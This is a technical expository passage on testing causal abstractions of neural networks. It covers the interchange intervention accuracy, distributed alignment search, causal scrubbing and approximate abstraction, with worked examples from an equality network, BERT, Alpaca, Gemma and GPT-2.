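Sofia may be right about A and B, but the experiment gives her no support. She accepts an action as do(B=5) only if A keeps its distribution, and that is exactly what she predicted. Anyone who believes that B causes A could argue in the same way. Given the same measurements, that model predicts that setting B to 5 will move A's average to 2.5 and halve its variance. Each side can then explain every outcome:

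| Outcome, with B always 5 | If A causes B, Omar must have | If B causes A, Omar must have |
|---|---|---|
| A varies as before | set B only | set B and also intervened on A |
| A is always 1 | set both | set both |
| A averages 2.5, with half the variance | set B and also intervened on A | set B only |

Jørgensen and colleagues make this precise by separating actions in the world from interventions in a model. An interpretation is a rule for deciding which of the model's interventions, if any, an action counts as. The obvious rule, taken from the mathematical definition, is that an action counts as an intervention if it gives the target variables the intended behavior, leaves every other variable's dependence on its parents unchanged, and creates no new dependencies. But an action meets these conditions exactly when its result matches the model's prediction for that intervention.

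Under this circular interpretation, a failed prediction shows only that the action was a different intervention or not an intervention at all. Any model that fits the data gathered without interventions therefore also predicts the effects of interventions correctly, and no experiment can refute it.

### The impossibility result

One might hope to avoid the circle with a better interpretation. Jørgensen and colleagues list four requirements that each look reasonable:

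- **D1:** If an action has exactly the result that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- **D2:** An action does not count as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
- **D3:** Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
- **D4:** An action that creates dependencies that the model's graph rules out does not count as an intervention.

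They prove that only the circular interpretation meets all four, at least for actions that change the distribution of the variables. Suppose an action counts as intervention d. By D4, its result is compatible with the graph, so some intervention e in the model predicts exactly this result, if necessary by replacing the rule of every variable. By D3, adding e to the interventions under consideration does not change whether the action counts as d. By D1, the action also counts as e, so by D2, d and e must predict the same result. The action can therefore count as d only if it has the result predicted for d, which was Sofia's rule.

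### Interpretations that allow refutation

A model can be refuted only if the interpretation drops at least one of the four requirements. One option is to drop D1 and accept only perfect interventions, which cut a variable off from its usual causes. Variables that are not intervened on must still depend on their parents or, if they have no parents, keep their distribution.

Jørgensen and colleagues use the perfect-intervention interpretation to refute a model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease. In their example, the average heart disease score is 2 × LDL − HDL. In observational data, the score rises by half a point per unit of total cholesterol, so the model predicts the same increase under interventions on total cholesterol. But an action that raises average LDL by 1 raises the total by 1 and the score by 2. Under the perfect-intervention interpretation, this action is an intervention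 on total cholesterol, so the model is wrong. A defender using the circular interpretation could instead say that the action must have interfered with heart disease directly.

Another option is to drop D2, so that any action that changes B to 5 counts as do(B=5), whatever else it does. Omar's second attempt then refutes Sofia's model, even if A causes B. The drawback of this interpretation is that a model can fail just because someone can change two variables at once.

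Under a less strict interpretation, only the simplest action that sets the variable counts as an intervention. For example, if people in a study of smoking also take up exercise, they have not taken the simplest action, and the study no longer measures the effect of smoking alone. But "simplest" is hard to define. Imagine six positions, three to the left of a starting point and three to the right. On each side, the middle position is two steps away and the other two are three steps away. On the left, the middle position has a reward of −1 and the other two have a reward of +1. A model predicts that a person who goes left will get +1 two-thirds of the time. The model is correct if the simplest way to go left is to pick one of the three positions at random. If the simplest way is to take the fewest steps, the model is wrong, because the person always ends up at the middle position and gets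 −1.

In the paper's appendix, Jørgensen and colleagues consider what this means for causal abstraction. The map ω doesn't determine which actions carry out the low-level interventions that it translates. Using another map to specify those actions would require a model at a still lower level, where the same problem would recur. They regard neural networks as an exception. A network is built as a causal model, with its wiring as the graph, so there is no doubt about what it means to intervene on a neuron. Even the circular interpretation is harmless at that level, because we already know from the network's design which model is right.

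The appendix also shows that a valid abstraction can make wrong predictions about actions. For example, a variable X that is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability can be encoded as two independent binary digits. The two-digit model is a τ-abstraction in Beckers and Halpern's sense. Setting X to 1 makes both digits 0. Without D2, this counts as setting the second digit to 0, so the model wrongly predicts that the first digit will still be 0 or 1 with equal probability.

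### Which writes set B2

In an experiment on a network, the action is specified exactly, as a list of neurons and the values to write to them. Omar and Sofia had no independent way to tell whether an action had also targeted A, but here we can check whether H1 or H2 is on the list. Other interventions on AI systems are less clearly defined. Jørgensen and colleagues mention attempts to make a language model more honest, which could use any of several training procedures, and there is no shared understanding of whether these are the same intervention.

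For the equality network, the open question is which writes count as setting B2. A researcher who answers it by looking for writes that produce the predicted output risks repeating Sofia's mistake. (This is an inference from the impossibility result, which concerns actions in general.)

As an extreme case, suppose a researcher wants to show that the hand-built network follows the rival circuit, which compares the first object with the third and the second with the fourth, then checks whether the results agree. For each input and each intervention on the rival's variables, the researcher works out the predicted output and looks for a write that produces it. Such a write always exists, because writing 0 to all four neurons of the second hidden layer gives Y = 0 ("match") and writing 1, 0, 0, 0 gives Y = 1 ("no match"). If these writes count as setting the rival's variables, the rival passes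 every test, even though the network never compares the first object with the third.

Testing on held-out inputs would not expose this. The procedure works equally well on new inputs because the researcher checks the rival circuit on each one before choosing what to write.

The rival fails if we require that setting a variable to a given value means making the same write on every input. The inputs 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 0, 0 both put every hidden neuron at 0, so any fixed write to hidden neurons gives the same output on both. But if we set the rival's second comparison to "same", it predicts "match" for 1, 1, 1, 1, where the first and third objects are equal, and "no match" for 1, 1, 0, 0, where they differ, so no fixed write can satisfy both predictions.

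Methods used on trained networks fall between this extreme and a choice made without looking at outputs. Distributed alignment search, for example, uses training to find directions in activation space along which overwriting the activations gives the predicted outputs. The search can fail because the same directions must work for every input. But success on the training examples is partly a result of the search itself, so it is weaker evidence for the high-level description when the search has more freedom.

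Held-out tests help because the researcher must commit to the directions before seeing the new results. Omar and Sofia could have done the same by agreeing on a procedure for setting B and keeping to it in the next experiment, whatever happened to A. If the directions only fit peculiarities of the training examples, held-out tests will probably show it.

Held-out tests are less help in choosing between circuits. Two researchers could each search for directions that suit a different circuit, and with enough freedom both might pass. The network's design settles which model is right at the level of neurons, but nobody designed B2 into a trained network. The choice of writes therefore needs some support besides the outputs it produces, and ordinary runs can provide it. In the hand-built network with inputs of 0 and 1, H3 and H4 are both 0 exactly when the two inputs in the second pair are equal.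 This gives a reason, before anyone tries the intervention, to treat writing 0 to both as setting B2 to 1, so the output could still prove the circuit wrong.

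## Testing the match by swapping activations

A researcher can tell from the hand-built network's weights which values of H3 and H4 stand for "second pair same", but a trained network's weights are usually too complicated for this. With an interchange intervention, the researcher doesn't need to work out the values, because they are copied from the activations in a run on an input whose second pair is the same. The researcher still has to choose which neurons to overwrite.

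### One swap on the equality task

Every swap uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the network on the base and overwrites part of its activations with values from a run on the source. Suppose the base is (1, 1, 1, 0), the source is (0, 1, 1, 1), and the hypothesis is that H3 and H4 carry B2.

1. Predict the answer with the circuit. The source gives B2 = 1, because its second pair is the same. Running the circuit on the base with B2 fixed at 1 gives B1 = 1 and C = 1, so the prediction is "match".
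2. Run the network on the source and record H3 and H4. Both are 0.
3. Run the network on the base. Its first hidden layer is 0, 0, 1, 0. Overwriting H3 and H4 with the recorded values changes the layer to 0, 0, 0, 0, and the remaining layers then give Y = 0.
4. Compare the answers. Y = 0 means "match", as predicted.

The correct answer for both inputs is "no match", since each contains one equal pair and one unequal pair. So the network can't have output "match" by keeping the base's answer or copying the source's. If the researcher copied the activations of all four neurons in the layer, the network would give the source's answer and the test would fail.

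### Interchange intervention accuracy

A single success could be luck, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the two answers agree:

IIA = (1/N) × Σ [ Network(b, with H3 and H4 from s) = Circuit(b, with B2 from s) ]

The sum runs over N pairs of a base b and a source s. The bracket counts as 1 if the answers agree and 0 if they don't. When each object is 0 or 1, there are 16 × 16 = 256 pairs, and it is possible to work out the IIA of any choice of neurons:

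| Neurons copied from the source | Pairs that agree | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| H3 and H4 | 256 | 100% |
| H3 only | 176 | 69% |
| H1 to H4 | 128 | 50% |
| Copies of H3 and H4 with outgoing weights of zero | 128 | 50% |

The copies in the last row cannot affect the output, yet they score 50 percent because the base and the source have the same value of B2 in half of the pairs, and for those pairs the circuit predicts that the swap will change nothing. An IIA is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a useless swap would score on the same pairs. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) addresses this by reporting separate scores for pairs on which the swap should change the variable and pairs on which it should not. The useless copies would score 0 percent on the first group and 100 percent on the second.

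### Where the values come from

Instead of swapping activations, a researcher could set neurons to zero, to their average or to random noise. The usual reason to prefer swaps is that they set each component only to values it takes on some input (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025, *MIB*). *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, also argues that zeros and averages test the wrong claim. They show what happens when a component is deleted, but researchers usually want to know whether the network uses the information in it. Swapping in a value from another input keeps the component within its normal range and removes only its connection to the current input.

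This advantage applies to each copied part on its own, but the combination of that part with the rest of the base run may still be new. Suppose the second pair is 0, 1 in the base and 1, 0 in the source, and the researcher copies only H3. H3 is then 1 from the source and H4 is still 1 from the base, but no input can make both of them 1. In a large network, a swap may give the predicted answer through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

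### What a matching output leaves open

The consistency condition for abstraction requires the whole high-level state to match, but IIA usually compares only the final answers. When a researcher swaps H3 and H4, the circuit also predicts that B1 will keep its value, but the test doesn't check this.

Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, point out that IIA depends only on the high-level model's output after the swap, regardless of the model's other variables, rules or graph. For example, we could remove B1 from the circuit and let the last step compare A1 with A2 directly. This model predicts the same answers as the original for every swap of B2, so the two have the same IIA on those swaps. Evidence for B1 therefore has to come from swaps of B1, and evidence that the network keeps B1 and B2 separate has to come from swaps of both. A researcher can swap both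 by taking H1 and H2 from one source and H3 and H4 from another.

### BERT and the largest consistent subset

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues reported an early large application of this test. They studied BERT, a language model from Google, after training it further to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences contain several quantifiers and negations. For instance, "every silly professor sells not every book" neither implies nor contradicts the same sentence with "chair" in place of "book". The high-level model is a tree that computes the relation between matching words, then between matching phrases, and finally between the whole sentences.

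BERT answered 88.5 percent of the test questions correctly, and an older type of network, a BiLSTM, answered 46.3 percent. To see whether BERT used the steps of the tree, the researchers tested one step at a time, such as the relation between the two objects ("book" and "chair"). They took 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly and swapped activations between all million ordered pairs at each location in the network.

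They measured success by the largest subset of the 1,000 examples in which every swap, in both directions, gave the predicted answer, not by an average. At least one swap in the subset had to change the answer, which ruled out locations with no influence. For almost every step of the tree, they found a sizable subset for BERT and a much smaller one for the BiLSTM. A probe could detect the relation between the objects at nearly every location they tried, but swaps worked at only a few.

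There are two reasons for caution. The researchers found each subset by looking at the results, so there is no rule for deciding whether a new pair of sentences belongs to it. They had also trained BERT on separate examples of the relations between phrases, and without those examples its test accuracy fell to 54.5 percent. So the experiment is evidence that a network uses intermediate steps it was taught, which is less surprising than if it had discovered them itself.

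The search was also slow. Testing one step of the tree in one layer took more than an hour on average, and there were 154 combinations of step and layer. Even so, the researchers tried only whole activation vectors at selected words, not directions within them.

### Distributed alignment search

Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in their 2023 paper on distributed representations to replace this trial and error with training. They illustrate it with a network that computes "P and Q" using two hidden neurons. With rounded weights, the network is:

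- H1 = 0.94 × P − 0.34 × Q
- H2 = 0.34 × P + 0.94 × Q
- The answer is "true" if H1 + H2 is greater than 1.8.

Suppose P = 0 and Q = 1 in the base, and both are 1 in the source. Taking P from the source should make the answer "true". Copying only H1, the neuron that seems to represent P, gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the answer is still "false". The swap fails because (H1, H2) is (P, Q) rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron depends on both inputs. If we rotate both pairs of activations back, copy the first coordinate from the source into the base, and then rotate the result forward, the neurons become 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, so the answer is "true".

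In a trained network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. DAS finds one as follows:

1. Choose a layer and a number of coordinates, k, for the variable. Start with a random rotation R.
2. Choose a base and a source, and use the circuit to predict the answer after the swap.
3. Run the network on both inputs up to the chosen layer and apply R to both activation vectors.
4. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector.
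5. Undo the rotation and run the rest of the network.
6. Measure how little probability the network gives to the predicted answer, and adjust R slightly to increase it. The network's own weights stay fixed.
7. Repeat with other pairs, then calculate IIA with the final R.

If h(b) and h(s) are the activation vectors for the base and the source, the swap produces the vector h(b) + P × (h(s) − h(b)), where P is the projection onto the first k rotated directions. So the rotation R affects the result only through the subspace those directions span.

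On the equality task with random vectors as objects, Geiger and colleagues used a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons each. With eight coordinates for each of the two relations, DAS reached an IIA of 100 percent in the first layer, while a search through groups of neighboring neurons reached only 60 percent. In the third layer, DAS did no better than chance. When the high-level variable was the identity of the first object, DAS stayed close to 50 percent in every layer. These results are probably a little too high because they come from the training pairs and the best of three runs. But DAS failed for the wrong variable, which suggests that it does not produce a high IIA for every hypothesis in a network this small.

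That protection weakens as networks grow. Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on networks with random weights, which perform at chance on the equality task. DAS could not raise IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because there were many more directions to search.

The researchers also tested BERT on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The high-level model had one variable for whether the first word implies the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. DAS again reached an IIA of 100 percent, using 256 of the 768 coordinates in layer 9 for each variable. The researchers then searched inside the subspace for the first variable and found that it separated almost perfectly into one part for each word's identity (an IIA of 97 to 98 percent). BERT apparently represented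 the two words there, and copying both words also copies the relation between them. When the researchers searched the equality network in the same way, they found no trace of the first object's identity in the subspace for "first pair same".

### Scaling the search to Alpaca

DAS requires choosing k, and trying many values takes a lot of compute in a large model. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduced Boundless DAS, which learns k along with the rotation. At first, each coordinate of the new vector is a mixture of the base and the source. Training shifts the boundary between coordinates that come mostly from the source and those that come mostly from the base, and gradually makes it sharp. In successful runs, each variable took up 5 to 10 percent of the coordinates.

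They applied it to Alpaca, an early instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. They prompted the model to say yes only if a price lay between two amounts, and it answered correctly 85 percent of the time. They then compared four high-level models, all of which solve the task. The table shows the highest IIA they found for each, next to the approximate score with a random rotation.

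| Variables in the high-level model | Highest IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% | 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper limit | 86% | 50% |
| The midpoint of the two limits | 70% | 60% |
| The two limits together, as one variable | 72% | 60% |

Suppose the base input has a price of $1 and limits of $2 and $6, and the source input has a price of $9 and limits of $3 and $7. The answer for both is no. If we replace the base's value for "above the lower limit" with the source's, both conditions hold and the predicted answer is yes.

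The first two high-level models clearly fit better than the others. Of those two, the one-variable model contains fewer claims that could be wrong, and Wu and colleagues found that aligning two variables at once is harder. The small difference in fit between the two models is therefore not evidence that Alpaca checks only the lower limit.

The rotation had 16.8 million adjustable numbers, so it might have been able to produce the predicted answers in any network. To check this, the researchers ran the method on a model of the same size with random weights. IIA reached 69 percent at some positions, about the same as always giving the most frequent answer (66 percent). It fell to 0 when they changed the prompts, whereas the results for Alpaca held up.

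### A common benchmark

Until 2025 most researchers chose their own tasks and controls, which made methods hard to compare. Mueller and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) standardized the tasks, high-level models and input pairs. One of its two tracks scores methods for locating causal variables, mostly by IIA and only on inputs that the network answers correctly.

The pairs distinguish between variables that are easy to confuse. One task is a multiple-choice question with four labeled options. Suppose the options in the base are labeled A, B, C and D and the first is correct, while those in the source are labeled P, Q, R and S and the fourth is correct. After the swap, the network should answer D if the swapped activations carry the position of the correct option, and S if they carry its label.

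Another task is two-digit addition, where the hypothesis is that the network carries the one as people do. Suppose the base is 17 + 25, which needs a carry, and the swap takes the carry from 30 + 47, which doesn't need one. The network should then answer 32 instead of 42.

The benchmark compares DAS with simpler choices of what to swap. One method learns which neurons to swap. Another learns which features to swap from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The simplest copies the whole activation vector. The table shows the average IIA over layers, with the best layer in parentheses, for Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The last two rows come from Muratore and Mathis, who added a random subspace as a control and tested their own method, Programmable Semantic Interventions (PSI).

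| What the researchers swap | Position of correct option, Gemma | Carry, Gemma | Carry, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace learned by DAS | 77 (93) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Selected neurons | 63 (84) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 51 (65) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
| Whole activation vector | 44 (77) | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |
| Random subspace | 33 (33) | 26 (26) | 26 (26) |
| Subspace learned by PSI | 76 (92) | 38 (46) | 52 (64) |

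DAS did best overall in the benchmark's original comparison. This is unsurprising, since it was the only method that used the high-level model to learn its directions. Autoencoder features were generally no better than plain neurons, even though researchers had designed them to be more interpretable.

The results also depend heavily on the variable. For the answer letter (not shown), copying the whole vector reached 100 percent in Gemma's best layer. This is weak evidence of an interesting internal variable, because copying the whole vector late in the network may just copy the source's finished answer. DAS had a clear advantage on the position of the correct option, which is a harder test.

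Mueller and colleagues describe the results for the carry as no better than chance in Gemma and only faintly positive in Llama. These models may add without a carry, or they may store it in a form that no rotation can isolate. In the *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which used the same benchmark, methods with non-linear components did substantially better on the causal-variable track, but their flexibility also makes success easier to achieve.

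### Faster searches and less supervision

Work in 2026 has mainly reduced the computation needed for the search. DAS has to train a rotation at each layer to find out whether the layer is worth searching. PLOT first swaps activations at many candidate sites and records how each swap changes the output. It does the same for each variable in the high-level model, then matches variables to sites with similar effects. A researcher can use the matched sites directly or run DAS only at those sites.

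On Gemma's multiple-choice task, Chang and colleagues report an average IIA of 89.6 percent for a full DAS search, which took about 510 minutes. DAS guided by PLOT reached 87.5 percent in 25 minutes. On the equality task, PLOT used individual neurons without rotation and reached 99.3 percent in 4 seconds, while DAS reached 99.7 percent in 184 seconds.

The direct version of PLOT multiplies the difference between the source and base activations by an adjustable strength, so it is not quite a swap. It can write values that neither run produced, which loses some of the advantage of copying from real runs.

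Chang and colleagues also trained a small recurrent network to add four-bit numbers and used DAS to locate its carries, with an IIA of 99.1 percent. So DAS can find a carry when a network represents one. But this network reads the digits one position at a time and has to pass the carry to the next step, while a language model can add in other ways.

PSI requires the researcher to specify less than DAS, which needs a complete high-level model to calculate the predicted answers. Since IIA uses only those answers, Muratore and Mathis ask the researcher only for a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them. For the multiple-choice task, the list contains the four labels, and the rule is that the base should take on the source's position. The targets come from the network's own probabilities for the labels.

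Muratore and Mathis found that PSI and DAS perform about equally well with the same data and amount of training. This shows how little of a high-level model the usual test involves. A subspace can score over 90 percent for "position of the correct option" even if no one has proposed how the network finds that position.

Using the network's own answers also helps when the network is wrong. Muratore and Mathis looked at swaps from school science questions that Gemma had answered incorrectly. The base took on Gemma's wrong answer in 85.9 percent of cases with PSI, compared with 72.1 percent when they trained the subspace on the correct answers. Someone who wants to explain what the network does, including its mistakes, would prefer the PSI subspace. But the subspace trained on correct answers scored slightly higher on the benchmark, which counts agreement with the correct answer.

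### Causal scrubbing

IIA tests the parts of the network that a researcher chooses to swap. Causal scrubbing also tests the claim that everything else is irrelevant. The researcher draws the network as a graph, draws the hypothesis as a smaller graph, and states which parts correspond. Working back from the output, the procedure then replaces activations in every way that the hypothesis permits:

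- If a part is supposed to carry a variable, its activations come from a random input on which the variable has the same value.
- If a part is supposed to be irrelevant, its activations come from any random input.

A single run mixes activations from many inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well on average as it did before the swaps. Redwood Research applied the method to networks including a small one that checks whether parentheses balance.

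Causal scrubbing is stricter than IIA about the parts of a network that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant. Suppose someone claims that H3 and H4 carry B2 and that the rest of the first hidden layer is irrelevant. With inputs of 0 and 1, swapping H3 and H4 still gives an IIA of 100 percent. Causal scrubbing also fills H1 and H2 with values from a random input, which lowers the network's accuracy from 100 to 50 percent.

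But it can also miss a failure that IIA detects. Suppose each pair of objects is (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, 0) or (200, 0), which makes 16 possible inputs. The hand-built network gets 14 right and fails on (1, 0, 200, 0) and (200, 0, 1, 0), because one difference is more than 199 times the other. Swapping H3 and H4 gives an IIA of 87.5 percent, since the answer is wrong whenever the swap combines a difference of 1 with a difference of 200.

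Suppose we apply causal scrubbing to the full circuit and measure performance by accuracy. On the input 1, 0, 1, 0 both pairs are different, so each pair's activations can be replaced with those from any input where that pair is different. The two differences become 1 or 200 at random, and the network, which answered this input correctly before, is now wrong half the time. It previously got 1, 0, 200, 0 wrong and now gets it right half the time. These changes cancel out, so average accuracy stays at 87.5 percent. By this measure the circuit completely explains the network's performance, even though differences of 1 and 200 are not interchangeable.

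The two tests disagree because IIA compares each answer with the circuit's prediction, while causal scrubbing compares averages. Causal scrubbing also replaces activations only with ones that have the same high-level value, so it never tests what happens when B2 changes while B1 stays the same. Redwood Research acknowledges that the method tests only whether the hypothesis groups inputs correctly and cannot rule out every wrong hypothesis.

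### Networks with a known answer

When a search for a variable fails, as it did for the carry in Gemma, researchers can't easily tell whether the network lacks the variable or the method missed it. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes this as a clear limitation of testing one proposed alignment after another, and presents interchange intervention training as a response. This training uses the same objective as DAS but adjusts the network instead of the rotation. The researcher first chooses which neurons should encode B2, then trains the weights until swapping those neurons' activations gives the circuit's answers.

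Researchers can check their methods on networks whose structure is known. Mueller and colleagues trained a network to use a known circuit to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". They then tested how well various methods identified the circuit's connections. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the best method scored 0.81 and a random ranking scored 0.44. Such a test can show which connections a method missed and which it identified falsely, but a network trained to follow a clean circuit may be easier to analyze than one that learned the task by itself.

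## How much mismatch an approximate description may have

The circuit matches the hand-built network exactly on inputs of 0 and 1, but descriptions of trained networks are rarely exact. The best high-level model of Alpaca predicted Alpaca's output correctly for 90 percent of swaps and violated the consistency condition on the other 10 percent. Most scientific models would fail this test. The ideal gas law is inaccurate for real gases, yet it helps people understand and control them. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) use this example to argue for a graded condition that replaces the yes-or-no test with a distance.

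### A distance between predicted and actual states

The mismatch is the largest distance between the high-level states on the two sides of the consistency equation:

mismatch(L, H) = max over i of distance( τ(Run(L under i)), Run(H under ω(i)) )

The maximum covers every allowed intervention on every input. H is an approximate abstraction of L with tolerance α if the mismatch is at most α. When α is 0, this is exact abstraction.

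The user has to choose the distance. One option is to square the difference in each high-level variable, multiply it by a weight, add up the results and take the square root. A user who doesn't care about a variable can give it a weight of 0. IIA in effect gives B1 and B2 a weight of 0, because it compares only the final answers.

### Worst case and average

For the same 16 inputs, made from the pairs (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, 0) and (200, 0), we can define the distance as 1 if the network's answer differs from the circuit's prediction and 0 otherwise. Some swaps of H3 and H4 fail, so the worst-case mismatch is 1, as it would be if only one swap failed or if all of them did. The average mismatch, 0.125, is more informative here.

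In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues leave open how to compare two states, how likely each intervention is, and how to summarize the results. Their example is a high-level model that rounds numbers down to a multiple of 10 before adding them. For 12 + 25 it gives 10 + 20 = 30, which is correct because 37 also rounds down to 30. For 17 + 25 it again gives 30, but the true sum, 42, rounds down to 40. The model is off by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. If all pairs are equally likely, the average error is 4.5, although each individual error is either 0 or 10.

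For situations like this, Beckers and colleagues also define the probability that the error reaches a chosen size. Here, the probability of an error of 10 is 45 percent, which matters more than the average error to someone who can tolerate an error of at most 5.

They also allow averaging the error over the ways of carrying out a high-level intervention. When people set a thermostat to 70°F, they ignore the possibility that one corner of the room will be scorching and the rest freezing. In the cholesterol example, two blood states with a total of 200 had risks of 60 and 120. If 90 percent of patients reach the first state, a model that predicts a risk of 60 is off by 6 on average and by 60 in the worst case. If the proportions are reversed, the average error rises to 54.

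Geiger and colleagues think the right measure of mismatch depends on how the description will be used. For some inputs, safety may require a perfectly faithful description, while for others an occasional failure matters less. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is an average, so it gives a worst-case guarantee only if it is 100 percent and covers every relevant swap. The score also depends on which pairs of inputs the researcher tests.

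### The base-rate trap

Suppose a researcher draws the objects for the equality task at random from 20 shapes. The two objects in a pair are then the same only 5 percent of the time, so the base and the source have different values of B2 in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5 percent of cases. Swapping B2 should change the answer only in those cases. Neurons with no influence on the output would therefore score 90.5 percent.

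In general, if a swap should change the answer in a share q of the pairs, then

IIA = q × (success rate where the answer should change) + (1 − q) × (success rate where it should not)

With q at 10 percent, a site with no effect scores 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 90 percent. A site that does carry the variable, but succeeds on only 80 percent of the pairs where the answer should change and 90 percent of the others, scores lower, at 89 percent.

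If the answer should change in half the pairs, the useless site scores 50 percent and the imperfect one scores 85 percent. Researchers can avoid this problem by balancing the pairs this way or by reporting the two success rates separately, as PLOT does. At a minimum, they can compare IIA with 1 − q, the score of a site that does nothing.

### Changing two variables at once

High scores for B1 and B2 separately don't show how well the description holds when both change. Beckers and colleagues include interventions on several variables at once in their distance measure because some models differ only when variables are changed together.

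A network could store B1 and B2 in two groups of neurons and also compute the answer from the input by a separate path. Its last layer outputs the separately computed answer if both stored values are correct for the input, and the opposite answer otherwise. A swap that changes one relation flips the answer, as it should under the circuit, so IIA is 100 percent for each variable. Changing both relations should leave the answer unchanged, but this network flips it. When the objects are 0 or 1, a quarter of the swaps that take B1 from one source and B2 from another change both relations, so IIA for joint swaps is 75 percent.

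The hand-built network cannot fail in this way. A joint swap overwrites its whole first hidden layer, so it gives the same result as a single swap with the first source as the base. In larger networks, a joint swap usually leaves other activations from the base in place, so it needs a separate test. There are also many more joint swaps than single ones. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, which Geiger and colleagues combine into 81² = 6,561 tests with one source and 81³ = 531,441 with two.

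### Different models for different inputs

An IIA of 70 percent could mean that a description is right for some inputs and wrong for others, or that it is misleading throughout. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) explore the first possibility in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, then used DAS to test whether each layer held the separate numbers, the sum of two of them or the total.

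Up to layer 4, DAS could locate each number. By layer 11, it could locate only the total. In between, the sum of the first two numbers fit better than the other partial sums, but not perfectly. Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the network represents different quantities for different inputs.

Pîslar and colleagues' combined model divides the inputs into cells and uses a different high-level model in each. For example, when adding numbers, it could start with the first two if the first number is small and with the last two if it is larger. Inputs that fit none of these models are assigned to a trivial model, whose only intermediate variable is the final answer. The trivial model is always accurate but explains nothing, so the strength of a hypothesis is the share of inputs assigned to the other models. Pîslar and colleagues make this share as large as they can while keeping IIA above a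 chosen threshold.

Their clearest numbers are for a second task, in which GPT-2 small evaluates formulas such as "not (X and not Y)" on 64 possible inputs. One causal model has a variable for X, and another has a variable for X′, which is X after any "not" directly in front of it. When the required IIA was 100 percent, each model covered at most half of the inputs, while the two combined covered 75 percent. Another combination covered 88 percent, although neither of its models reached 50 percent alone. At a threshold of 80 percent, every single or combined model covered all the inputs.

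A threshold of 80 percent is very lenient for this task. Swapping X should change the answer only if X differs between the two inputs and the rest of the formula doesn't already settle the answer. This happens in a quarter of the pairs, so a site with no effect is correct on the rest and scores about 75 percent.

The results at 100 percent need the same caution. Suppose a site has no effect, and we assign the 32 inputs where X is true to the model for X. No swap among these inputs should change anything, so every swap succeeds. Of the remaining inputs, we then assign the 16 where X′ is false to the model for X′. The two models now cover 75 percent of the inputs with perfect accuracy, even though the site has no effect. Two cells chosen for such a site could not cover 88 percent, so that result is stronger evidence.

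Pîslar and colleagues also count only swaps between inputs in the same cell, which can miss failures between cells. For example, the hand-built network answers 14 of its 16 inputs correctly. In nine of these, neither pair differs by 200, and in the other five, neither pair differs by 1. Every swap of B2 within either set succeeds, but 18 of the 90 swaps between the sets fail because they combine a difference of 1 with a difference of 200. If we used the equality circuit for both sets and ignored the swaps between them, we would get a perfect score for all 14 inputs.

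### Finding where a description works

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses the pattern of failures to improve the description. It builds a graph with a point for each input and connects two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions. It then looks for large sets of inputs, called buckets, in which at least 98 percent of the pairs are connected, and trains a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to. The study of BERT had no such way to assign new inputs to its consistent subsets.

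Their first test used a version of GPT-2 small trained to compute "(P and Q) or R", where P, Q and R are comparisons between symbols in the input. DAS found a site that appeared to carry the final answer, with an IIA of 78 percent. In the main bucket, "P and Q" was almost always false, so the answer almost always equaled R, which suggests that the site carried only R. The score fits this explanation, because if each comparison is true half the time, a site that carries only R would score 81 percent when tested as the final answer. A site with no effect would score 53 percent.

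Li and colleagues then added "P and Q" as a separate variable and repeated the procedure, which led them to the individual variables P and Q. They thus recovered the whole formula, starting from a model with only the final answer. The result also counts against "(P or R) and (Q or R)", which gives the same outputs.

In another test, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered questions such as "Who filled a cup?" The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer through the statement's position in the list. 24 percent of input pairs were connected. The successful bucket consisted mainly of questions about the first three statements and the last one. IIA was 90 percent on new inputs that a classifier selected by this rule, and 98 percent when the classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder. These are strong results for that part of the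 list, because a site with no effect would score 25 percent if the four positions are equally common.

High scores within a bucket can also be uninformative. Li and colleagues looked for a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B that carries the language people speak in a given city. Its IIA was 14.3 percent overall but about 98 percent within a bucket of English-speaking cities and within another of Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should not change the model's answer, so a subspace with no effect on the answer would also score well. The low overall score is better evidence of whether the subspace carries language, and Li and colleagues conclude that in general it does not. They acknowledge that most of their hypotheses had a single variable, and that large buckets may be harder to find when several variables interact.

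### Guarantees for tests that change along the way

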